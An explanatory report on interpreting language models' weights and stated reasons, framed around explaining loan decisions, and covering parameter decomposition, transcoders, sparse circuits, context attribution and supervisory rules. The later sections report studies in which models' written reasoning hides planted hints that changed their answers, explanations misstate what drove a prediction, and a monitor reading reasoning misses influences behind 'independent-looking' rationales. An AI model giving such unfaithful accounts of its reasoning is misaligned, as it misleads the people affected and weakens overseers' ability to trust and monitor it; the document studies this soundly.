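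### Why the model writes "her"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction, using the same random and worst-case tests, and were left with 150. They then estimated how strongly each piece influenced later ones:

influence = sensitivity × reading of the earlier piece × its importance score

Sensitivity is how much the later piece's reading changes per unit of change in the earlier piece's reading. Leaving aside the importance score, multiplying the sensitivity by the earlier piece's reading is like multiplying a coefficient by an input, as in b₁x₁ in the insurer's formula, except that the sensitivity has to be measured again for every text.

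Two routes most strongly influence the prediction of "her". One starts at "princess", where pieces in the first layer respond to female names and related words. The last layer's attention then carries this information to the position of "lost". Removing a single piece at the end of this route from the full model makes "his" the most likely next word. The other route starts at "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns after verbs like it.

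A simpler search, without random or worst-case tests, selected only six pieces. With everything else switched off, they gave "her" a probability of 89.5%, higher than the full model's. But the six leave out pieces that raise or lower the probability of other words. When the researchers ran the omitted pieces at the most damaging strengths, the probability of "her" fell below 0.05%. In the same test with the 150 pieces, it fell only to 44.3%. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the research on finding small subnetworks inside large models has the same flaw.

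For "The prince lost", the simpler search found another six pieces, which predict "his". When the researchers ran the princess sentence with those six, the model also predicted "his". This suggests that the model writes "his" unless something in the text indicates a woman, so the male pronoun works rather like the intercept in a regression.

### Editing one piece by hand

If a description of a piece is right, an analyst should be able to change the piece and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a piece that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not to colons elsewhere. They kept the part that detects this character and replaced the vector the piece adds to the output with one that makes the letter "o" more likely. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

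The piece's reading is negative at emoticons, so the new vector had to point away from "o" for the two minus signs to cancel. An analyst who looked only at the vector would have expected the opposite effect.

The researchers compared the edit with ordinary training, in which they adjusted a small number of added weights using examples of the desired behaviour. Training on 947 examples changed the model's other predictions less than the edit did. Training on only ten had smaller side effects than the edit near emoticons but larger ones in the rest of the text, so the edit could be useful when examples are scarce. However, the researchers deliberately picked an easy task, one for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated pieces.

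*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, trained selected pieces of the same model. Its results improved when it switched to a single piece whose description mentioned only German. This is one small case, but it also suggests that the descriptions capture something real.

In a post announcing the method, Bushnaq and colleagues call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for use at scale. But GPT-3 has about 2,600 times as many parameters as the model they decomposed. A commenter on the announcement points out that the method would have trouble separating mechanisms that the model uses on every token if they are in the same layer. General grammar might depend on such mechanisms.

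### Replacing a layer with an approximation

A transcoder is a substitute for a feed-forward layer. Researchers train it to produce nearly the same output from the same input, but with many more units, of which only a few are active at a time. In a simple version, each unit computes

fᵢ = max(0, aᵢ · x − tᵢ)

where x is the vector that enters the layer, aᵢ is a list of numbers that determines what the unit responds to, and tᵢ is a threshold. The transcoder's output is the sum of fᵢ × dᵢ over all units, where dᵢ is a fixed vector for each one. Researchers call the units features, though these aren't input variables, and describe them by looking at the texts that activate them.

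An attribution graph shows how the active features influence each other and the next token in one text. This approach has worked on much larger models than parameter decomposition has so far. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic.

A transcoder feature resembles a rank-one piece, since both turn a single number into a multiple of a fixed vector. But the rank-one pieces add up to the model's own weights, whereas a transcoder is a separate network with its own weights. It may produce the right output in a different way from the layer it replaces, in which case an accurate explanation of the transcoder would be misleading about the model.

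Transcoders also tend to split one broad feature into several narrow ones when they are allowed more features. A larger transcoder might replace "late payment" with separate features for late rent, late card bills and late mortgage payments. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed their own method between half and four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counted slightly differently from before. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost as fast as the number available.

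On other measures, the comparison is closer. For the same number of active units, the pieces preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods for the same goal. The researchers also asked a language model to spot the one text that didn't belong among several that activated the same unit. It did about as well with pieces as with features, once they ignored importance scores below 0.1.

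Gao, Rajaram and colleagues object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) that attribution graphs don't fully explain why an attention head attends to some tokens and not others. The connections between features are also so noisy that researchers have to work out a new graph for each text. A bank can use one list of coefficients for every applicant, but an attribution graph for one loan letter doesn't show what the model will do with the next.

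### Connections that the model doesn't use

For any two features, the dot product of the vector that the first adds and the vector that the second reads with gives a weight between them. This weight is the same for every text, so a table of these weights would resemble a table of coefficients.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, explain why many entries in such a table would be meaningless. In the earlier example, three features shared two activations, in directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose a network only has to pass each feature on unchanged. Ideally, A would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to B and C, but its weights to B and C are −0.5 because two activations can't hold three independent directions. Olah and colleagues call these negative weights interference weights. They serve no purpose, but they are part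 of the calculation and weaken A and B when both are present.

Ignoring small weights does not reliably remove interference. In a toy network that packed 128 features into 16 dimensions, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size. Training a second copy of a network can help to separate them. In one of the simpler toy networks, the useful weights were large in both copies, while the interfering weights varied independently. Readers are asked to treat all of the note's claims with low confidence.

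A later paper from Anthropic found interference in a model trained on real text. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its feed-forward layer with a transcoder and calculated every direct weight between tokens, positions in the text, features and outputs. This produced about 331 million weights, more than a hundred for each original parameter.

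Some of these weights connect one named token directly to another, so an analyst can read them without interpreting any features. The largest one from "IN" raises the score for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make the predictions worse. It does little harm because other parts of the model lower the score for "utions" by more. An analyst who started with the largest weights, as a reviewer of a scorecard might, would start with a connection that has almost no effect.

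Large weights aren't always misleading. A feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to the pieces of Chinese characters it should predict, and these weights do improve the predictions. But an analyst can't tell from a weight's size whether it is misleading.

Turner and colleagues therefore also measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

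One feature in the study responds to line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, with nearly the opposite effect, so the two inputs almost cancel. Someone who looked only at the largest weights could wrongly conclude that the feature responds to certain positions. The lender that entered card utilisation twice, with coefficients of −0.05 and +0.03, had a similar problem.

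Removing the useless weights still leaves too many to read. About half of a random sample of the 331 million weights were helpful on average, although many of their effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Removing 85% of the weights would leave about 50 million, or 17 times the model's number of parameters. Turner and colleagues think that better filtering won't fix this and that researchers need to find better units. They expect similar interference between the pieces from parameter decomposition.

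Filtering out interference weights makes a description easier to read, but it also risks making it less faithful, because a weight that makes no difference on ordinary text may change the model's answer to unusual text. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that such weights help to explain why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a model.

### Training a model with mostly zero weights

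Researchers can also try to avoid these tangled connections from the start. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest entries in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

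The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, with everything else fixed at its average activation. These parts, called circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether the model closes quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the current position. The model then writes a double mark if the copied number is positive and a single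 one if it is negative. An analyst can say what each number measures and how it affects the output, much as with an input variable and its coefficient in a statistical model.

Such an explanation can be used to predict a model's mistakes. For example, one circuit closes nested lists, which are lists inside other lists. It estimates how deeply nested a list is from the average number of opening brackets per token so far. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.15, two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model treats the list as nested and closes both lists. If the same lists grow to 20 tokens, the average drops to 0.1 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would make this kind of mistake on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is stronger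 evidence for an explanation than fitting known examples.

Some circuits are less clear. The parts that close quoted text have 41 connections to the rest of the model, nine of which belong to the circuit. The main parts of the list circuit have 283 such connections, and smaller parts that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think the list circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day of a researcher's time.

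Making weights readable also limits a model's ability. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

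They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with small networks, called bridges, that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the number that represented the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary.

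Small circuits aren't necessarily faithful either. Turner and colleagues report that Jacob Drori repeated the sparse training and found circuits that were easy to interpret but didn't match what the model computed. Gao and colleagues' main test also fixes everything outside the circuit at its average, which they accept is an imperfect check. The six pieces that predicted "her" passed a similar test, but not the worst-case test.

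The sparse models make some single weights easier to describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found one in Gao and colleagues' model that matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". They also found a neuron that responds to numbers and has nine non-zero incoming weights, several of which matter for numbers of different lengths, such as single digits or three-digit numbers. Among weights with a large effect on the sparse models' predictions, about a quarter had a description that held up on new text. However, the share of weights that passed this test changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, so the comparison between sparse and ordinary models is more reliable than any single percentage.

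### Ending with named concepts

Developers can also leave most of the weights unreadable and change only the last step. In a concept-layer model, also known as a concept bottleneck model, the lower layers score the text on a fixed list of named concepts. The output then depends only on a weighted sum of these scores. A bank that wanted to assess applicants' letters could use a formula such as

ln(odds of repayment) = 2.0 − 1.5 × payment trouble + 0.9 × has caught up + 0.6 × steady income

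Suppose the model is given "I fell behind twice last year but have caught up since" and scores the three concepts 0.9, 0.8 and 0. The log-odds are 2.0 − 1.35 + 0.72 = 1.37. On the earlier scorecard's scale, payment trouble lowers this applicant's total by 39 points compared with a concept score of zero. The coefficients are ordinary, so the bank could check their signs, choose a baseline and rank the reasons as it would for any scorecard.

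The concept scores are still unexplained. In a scorecard, two late payments are a fact in the applicant's record, but a score of 0.9 for payment trouble is an estimate from layers that nobody can read. If those layers give letters with spelling mistakes a lower score for steady income, the formula will look reasonable even though the model penalises bad spelling. The bank can look for such errors by comparing the scores with people's judgements of the same letters, but this wouldn't explain how the model arrives at the scores.

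A score can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. If the model is trained only to make accurate final predictions, the lower layers may use small differences in the payment trouble score to encode something else that predicts default, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. Training the scores to match people's labels reduces this risk but requires many labelled texts. A developer might also add an unnamed part to the model for whatever the listed concepts miss. This could improve the predictions, but the coefficients would then explain only the part of the output that comes from the listed concepts.

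The approach works better for predicting a single outcome than for generating text. To generate text, a model must score every token in its vocabulary, so with 1,000 concepts and 100,000 tokens, the last step would have 100 million coefficients. An analyst could look up which concepts favoured "declined" over "approved" at one position, but the next word would need a new explanation.

### How a piece differs from a coefficient

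A concept layer has named inputs and ordinary coefficients, but it leaves the layers below unexplained. Parameter decomposition splits the weights of those layers into pieces, but an analyst then has to name each piece and may not find a suitable name.

Like a coefficient, a piece is part of the model's own formula. Each extra unit of its reading adds the same vector to the matrix's output, whatever the text. A piece is also less arbitrary than a single weight, because doubling the numbers that produce the reading and halving the vector leaves the piece unchanged, just as doubling 0.4 and halving 0.6 left their product at 0.24.

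But a piece's effect is constant only on the matrix's output. Later layers can amplify it, cancel it or be unaffected by it, so there is no equivalent of "each extra thousand kilometres adds 12 euros". A piece also consists of many numbers rather than one (3,840 in one of the small model's feed-forward matrices).

The names are also less reliable. A modeller decides before fitting the regression that x₁ will be distance driven, whereas an analyst has to guess from examples what a piece responds to. In Bushnaq and colleagues' study, the automatic descriptions sometimes missed part of what a piece did.

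The number of pieces is also a practical problem. A refused loan applicant can use about four reasons, but at 205 pieces per token, a 300-token loan letter would involve using pieces about 61,500 times. Even choosing "her" after three words took 150 pieces.

Pieces might be more useful to a reviewer with a specific concern. A bank worried about gender in its loan assessments could look for pieces that respond to women's names, remove them as it would delete a row from a scorecard, and score the same letters again. But one of the pieces on the route from "princess" to "her" responds to female names and words about women, and also to other texts, perhaps scientific ones. Removing it could change how the model treats letters that have nothing to do with gender.

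## Can influential inputs, or the model's own account, stand in for its weights?

A bank that has to explain why it refused a loan may not need to know what any of the language model's weights do. It could find out which passages in the applicant's file changed the answer, much as lenders do with the inputs of a boosted model, or it could ask the model for its reasons. Both methods give an explanation in ordinary words, but it may not match what the model computed.

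### Removing passages from a loan memo

For text, identifying influential inputs is called context attribution. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the method as splitting the context into units, such as retrieved documents, and scoring each unit's contribution to the response.

The simplest method removes one passage at a time. *ContextCite* (2024) uses it as a baseline for comparison:

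score = ln p(answer, given the whole prompt) − ln p(answer, given the prompt without the passage)

The analyst keeps the original answer fixed and measures how likely the model is to write it, so the random choice of words doesn't affect the result. For an answer of several tokens, p is the product of their probabilities.

Suppose a bank asks a language model to answer "approve" or "decline" after reading this memo: "She was late with two card payments last year. Her card issuer charged her two late fees. She has held the same job for six years."

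| What the model reads | Probability of "decline" | Score of the missing part |
|---|---|---|
| Whole memo | 80% | |
| Without the word "late" in the first sentence | 72% | 0.11 |
| Without the first sentence | 80% | 0 |
| Without the second sentence | 80% | 0 |
| Without the first and second sentences | 30% | 0.98 |
| Without the third sentence | 88% | −0.10 |

The first two sentences both score zero because each reports the same late payments. Those payments are most of the case against her, yet the date at the top of the memo would probably score zero too. The analyst sees that the payments matter only when she removes both sentences together, and in a fifty-page file she may not know which passages overlap.

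The word "late" seems to matter more than the sentence that contains it, probably because deleting the word garbles the sentence into "She was with two card payments last year". The second sentence still contains the information about the late payments, so the loss of that fact probably doesn't explain the drop to 72%.

The analyst could replace the word instead of deleting it, but "early" would make the first sentence contradict the second, and any other replacement would add a new claim. A lender with a table of credit data can fill in the average of 0.5 late payments, but there is no average sentence to fill in for text. Removing whole sentences avoids most of the bad grammar, though a later "both were under a week late" would then refer to nothing.

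Shapley values deal better with the duplicate. If the third sentence stays in, whichever of the other two is added first produces the whole effect, so they share the 0.98 equally. *ContextCite* removes many random sets of passages and fits a penalised linear regression to the results. Without the penalty, a regression on the plain probabilities would give each of the two sentences a coefficient of 25 percentage points. That correctly shows that both matter. But because the regression adds their effects, it can't represent that either sentence is enough, and it predicts 92.5% for the whole memo and 42.5% for the memo without either sentence, when the true figures are 80% and 30%.

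Researchers check such scores by making more deletions. In one test, they remove the highest-scoring passages and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. In another, they check whether the scores predict the relative effects of removing different sets of passages. *ContextCite* reports that its scores do well on the second test across several models and datasets. Both tests measure faithfulness only in a limited sense, namely whether the scores match the model's response to deletions.

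Influential inputs don't show how the model interpreted a passage. Suppose the memo names the applicant's employer, and the model learned in training that the company is close to bankruptcy. Deleting the name would show the bank that it counted against her, but not whether the model had inferred a risk to her salary or reacted to something else about the name.

Shapley values also need many runs of the model. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, calculated them for language models that estimated risks from tables of financial data. For a loan with 21 input variables, they used four random orders and five typical cases to fill in the unknown values:

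4 orders × 22 steps × 5 typical cases = 440 runs of the model

That is for one loan. A 300-token letter would need about 1,200 runs with four token orderings, even if the software deleted tokens and used no typical cases. TokenSHAP, a method for text that AlMarri and colleagues describe, also estimates each token's share from random samples. *AttriBoT* (2024) looks for ways to approximate leave-one-out scores with less computation and considers algorithms that use more than one model. A bank that used a second model this way would have to check that the second model's scores also hold for the model that assessed the applicant.

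### An exact formula for one prompt

Anyone who has the weights can use gradients instead of deleting words. Nobody can raise the word "late" by one unit, but software can multiply each number in its vector by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that number, then sum the results to get a figure for the word. A single backward calculation covers the whole prompt. But the gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to a vector, and the vectors close to that of "late" don't belong to any word. The figures for the tokens also don't generally add up to the model's output.

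Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found a way to make them add up. It relies on the fact that many non-linear steps in a language model multiply a number by a factor that depends on the input. One example is Swish, a smooth function used in many feed-forward layers:

Swish(x) = x × s(x)

where s(x) is a factor between 0 and 1. For x = 2 the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. If we freeze the factor at 0.88, the function becomes 0.88x, which is linear and gives exactly 1.76 at x = 2. The ordinary gradient at that point is 1.09, because it also counts the change in the factor, and 1.09 × 2 = 2.18 is not the function's output.

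Golden freezes the other non-linear steps too. In an attention layer, he fixes the proportions in which the layer mixes the tokens. Where the model rescales a vector to a standard length, he fixes the divisor. What remains is a linear formula for the model's final vector:

y = J₁x₁ + J₂x₂ + … + Jₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the vectors of the prompt's tokens, and each J is a matrix of coefficients. Golden tested the formula on models from several families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the largest with 70 billion parameters. At 32-bit precision, the formula's result differed from the model's own output by about a millionth of the output's normal variation. The method doesn't change the weights or the predictions.

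This looks like a regression. The model's last matrix turns y into scores for "decline" and "approve", so an analyst could write the log-odds between the two words as a sum of terms, one for each token in the memo.

But the J matrices apply only to one prompt, unlike a regression's coefficients, which apply to every case. If the analyst changes "late" to "early", the attention layers mix the tokens in different proportions and the factors in the feed-forward layers change, so the analyst must recalculate all the frozen values. In the Swish example, the frozen formula gives 0.88 for x = 1, where the true value is 0.73, and −1.76 for x = −2, where the true value is −0.24.

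The two-neuron network in the earlier credit example was easier to explain because each of its equations covered every applicant with the same neurons switched on. Golden writes that a language model has no regions where inputs share an equation like this, and that the matrices will be extremely different even a short distance from the original vectors. So the matrices reproduce the answer the bank already has, but the bank can't use them to work out what would have happened if the applicant had paid on time.

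The choice of what to freeze also affects the explanation. Some layers multiply two numbers that both depend on the text. Suppose one is 3 because of the word "late" and the other is 4 because of the word "two", so the product is 12. Freezing the 3 credits all 12 to "two", while freezing the 4 credits all 12 to "late", and both formulas are exact. Golden freezes the attention proportions, so a word that only directs attention to another word gets no credit for doing so.

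There are also a great many coefficients. In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's vector has 3,072 numbers, so each J has more than 9 million entries. The matrices for a 300-token letter would have about 2.8 billion entries in total, nearly as many as the model has parameters. Golden shows that a few directions account for most of each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of these directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". These words give a researcher some idea of the concepts involved, but they are too vague for a refusal notice.

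### Written reasoning and planted hints

Current language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, and they can also justify an answer afterwards. A bank could copy either text into a customer's file, where it would read much like a loan officer's note. However, the model produces both texts as it does any other, by predicting tokens, and nothing in that process ensures that they describe what caused the answer.

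In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they put misleading cues into prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

Researchers at Anthropic used a similar design in 2025 with two models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of planted hint. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so detail isn't evidence that a model's account is faithful.

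In a bank, a hint could be an ordinary remark in the memo that the branch manager is against the loan. The model may refuse the loan because of that remark but cite the applicant's card utilisation in its explanation. That explanation could be accurate about the applicant and still give the wrong reason for the refusal.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He asked them 498 questions and, for each question, hinted at the same wrong answer in six different ways. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint's influence in 69.7% of those runs. The share ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it did not reliably rise with model size.

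The result depends heavily on the judge. Young also used a second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Planted hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
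| Tags in the question contain it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion has the highest rate by keyword search but the second lowest by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment. This is probably because the keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. A response that mentions the professor but gives other reasons for the answer would count under the keyword search but might not under Claude Sonnet 4's judgment.

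DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, his criterion was broader and the model may have been updated, so the higher score doesn't show that the model became more honest. With scores this far apart, no single percentage describes how faithful a model is.

Customers usually see the final answer, not the reasoning before it. A rougher keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's downloadable model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young reads this gap as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, a bank that keeps only the final answer loses most of the evidence about what influenced that answer.

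### Does silence about a hint prove that the reasoning is false?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion makes a model consider option C more carefully, and the model finds an argument for C that determines its answer. The written argument would be part of the cause, so the account would be incomplete rather than invented. The hint tests can't easily tell an incomplete account from an invented one. An incomplete account may be good enough for someone checking a calculation, but not for a refusal notice, since US law doesn't let a lender leave out a principal reason.

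Another test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what the model will do in other cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves do help, but it includes an example of one that badly misleads. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a woman would earn more than $50,000 a year and gave her occupation as the main factor. When the researchers changed her from white and never married to Black and divorced, but kept her occupation the same, the model reversed its prediction. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

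The researchers chose this case because it was highly misleading, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. They also changed two facts at once, and either could have caused the reversal. A lender would want to know which, because both are protected characteristics under US credit law.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that written reasoning has become less informative in the company's newest model. In the tests it describes, a second model, the monitor, reads the first model's reasoning and tries to infer something about that model's behaviour. In some tests, the monitor has to detect whether a planted change in the prompt influenced the answer. The score reflects both missed cases and false alarms.

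GPT-6 Astra's reasoning scored lower than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter reasoning that often leaves out information the monitor needs. Some of Astra's reasoning was empty or nearly empty. The model can also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning.

When the researchers compared longer texts of equal length, the gap mostly closed but remained in two tests. In those tests, the planted change shifted the model's answers, while the reasoning contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". For a bank, this is a worse failure than an empty text, which an auditor can see is empty. In one of the two tests, which used health questions, Astra's final answers cited the planted change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so an auditor who reads only the reasoning can also miss something that the answer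 reveals.

OpenAI also found that Astra can control the wording of its reasoning much better than earlier models when told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitors can follow the model less well overall, but adds that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. This is reassuring about Astra's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model's stated reasons are correct.

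Banks can't yet choose a model by comparing published faithfulness results. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure and report faithfulness differently, while Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such results in its frontier safety reports.

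### Stated reasons and measured effects in lending

Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are very different from credit decisions. Two 2025 studies, by largely the same researchers, compared language models' stated reasons with Shapley values on financial data.

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave three small models the details of loans from the American platform LendingClub and asked for the probability that each loan would be fully repaid. They also asked the models whether each input variable had a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared some of the answers with Shapley values for 250 loans.

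All three models produced explanations in which a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. The measured effect agreed for two of them, but for Gemma-2-9B, the most accurate of the three, high ratios raised the estimated chance of repayment. A bank that copied Gemma's explanation into a refusal notice could have told an applicant that her debts counted against her when they had helped.

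The study examines only one other variable in this detail, LendingClub's own risk sub-grade, and for it the statements agreed with the measurements. The study also compares the models with LightGBM, a boosted model trained on the same kind of loans. The broad grade had an importance of 0.079 for Gemma and 0.013 for LightGBM, which relied most on the sub-grade. A sub-grade such as B3 already contains the grade B, so the two models may be using much the same information despite this large difference. They differ more clearly on the length of the loan, which hardly affected Gemma (0.002) but was the third most important input for LightGBM (0.023).

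The second study, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, covered more variables. AlMarri and colleagues asked four small models about numerical inputs for three tasks: company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences. They counted a model's answer as correct if it matched the direction in which the Shapley values moved as the input rose. With three possible answers, guessing would be right a third of the time.

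| Model | Correct on loan repayment (12 inputs) | Average over three tasks | Average when also asked for a short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.7% | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.7% | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.0% | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.3% | 25.0% | 29.4% |

The two weakest models did about as well as guessing. The researchers suspect that the models based their answers on the variables' names. A word like "profit" sounds favourable however the model uses the number. They suggest using neutral labels in the prompt instead to reduce this effect.

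These results are less damning than they look. The models had to judge each variable from its name alone, without seeing an applicant or any of their own predictions. Their reasons for a particular refusal, given with the applicant's file in view, might be more accurate or less so. The Shapley values aren't a perfect standard either, since the researchers estimated them from only four random orderings of the variables. Some of the models also predicted so poorly that there was little systematic behaviour to explain, and on licence expiry two of the four did worse than chance. All four have between 3 and 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the large commercial models that a bank would probably use now.

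Readers can't tell from the quality of an explanation whether it gives the model's real reasons. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes a language model trained to approve or refuse mortgages and to explain its decisions. Expert underwriters and prospective customers preferred its explanations to those of an untrained version for qualities including clarity, risk relevance and trust. These qualities are useful in a letter to a customer, but the readers were judging the text and couldn't see what had produced the decision.

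### Do loan officers do any better?

Supporters of using language models in lending can point out that human reasons have the same weakness. An officer may refuse an applicant on a vague impression, look through the file for something to write down, settle on her card utilisation and sincerely believe that this was the reason. Banks have relied on such notes for as long as they have employed loan officers, and the law accepts them if they relate to what the officer actually reviewed. On this view, demanding more of a language model would be unfair.

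The reply is that scorecards already give lenders something better than an officer's recollection. In the scorecard example, the refused applicant lost 26.0 points for late payments and 23.1 for utilisation compared with the average applicant. Both figures come from the same sum as her score, so an auditor could check them with a calculator.

A language model's written reasons have no such link to its answer. If they cite utilisation when the branch manager's remark decided the matter, an auditor can't tell from the text. The comparison with people therefore supports using a language model only where an officer would otherwise have used judgement, not in place of a scorecard. Bias in a model also affects every file the bank gives it, whereas an officer's prejudice affects only the files on his desk.

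In one respect the language model is easier to check than the officer, because the bank can have it judge a file again, as often as needed, with no memory of the earlier reading. If the model gives late payments as its reason, the bank can remove every sentence that mentions them and see whether "decline" becomes less likely. For the memo above, the probability would fall from 80% to 30%, which supports the stated reason.

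The bank can also change facts missing from the model's explanation, such as the applicant's name or marital status, one at a time. In the income example, testing only the stated reason would not have revealed the effect of race or marital status. But the bank has to think of each fact before testing it, whereas a scorecard lists all its inputs.

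## What do supervisors and firms accept for language models now?

A bank can check a language model's reasons only by changing one fact at a time, so the bank's supervisor must decide how much explanation to demand. In September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argued that supervisors may sometimes have to accept less explanation, provided banks test and restrict the model more. US supervisors issued their first detailed material on generative AI about a year later, and most of it is about limits, tests and records.

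### Rules that assume someone can explain the model

Guidelines on model risk seldom mention explainability, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that many of the guidelines' provisions depend on it. Validators have to judge whether a method is sound, and directors have to understand a model well enough to challenge it. Under the US guidance of 2011, staff who used a model also had to be able to question its assumptions when the results looked wrong. A loan officer can do that with a scorecard, for example by asking whether 17 points is too much to deduct for one late payment.

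Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that such requirements suit models with billions of parameters. They write that the parameters of a deep neural network interact in non-linear ways, so nobody can conclusively attribute an output to combinations of inputs. These interactions are a better argument than the number of parameters, since even the million-input regression discussed earlier had readable coefficients.

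The paper also points out that a bank would probably have to document and validate a language model more thoroughly than a scorecard used for the same loans, even though the language model is harder to explain. Banks have to rate the risk of each model, and riskier models need more thorough documentation and validation. The rating depends partly on complexity, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority counts a lack of explainability as a form of complexity.

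It makes sense to check a model more carefully when it is hard to understand. A bank can always run more tests, so the rule is impossible to satisfy only if the extra work must consist of explanations that nobody can give.

### Less explanation in return for more control

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still want banks to start with a readable model for critical decisions, or at least to use several explanation methods on one that isn't. A bank that prefers a complex model would have to justify it by comparing its performance with that of simpler models, including on inputs very different from the usual ones. The standard of explanation would depend on the use, so a bank would have to explain much more about a model that refuses loans than about one that helps staff search the company handbook.

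Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' most far-reaching proposal is a waiver for models that don't fully meet the standard. The model would have to perform unambiguously and significantly better than simpler ones, and fall short of the standard only to a limited extent. The second condition is hard to apply because, as they note, there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. It also seems to exclude most language models. The paper concludes that a lack of explainability may confine these models to low-risk activities.

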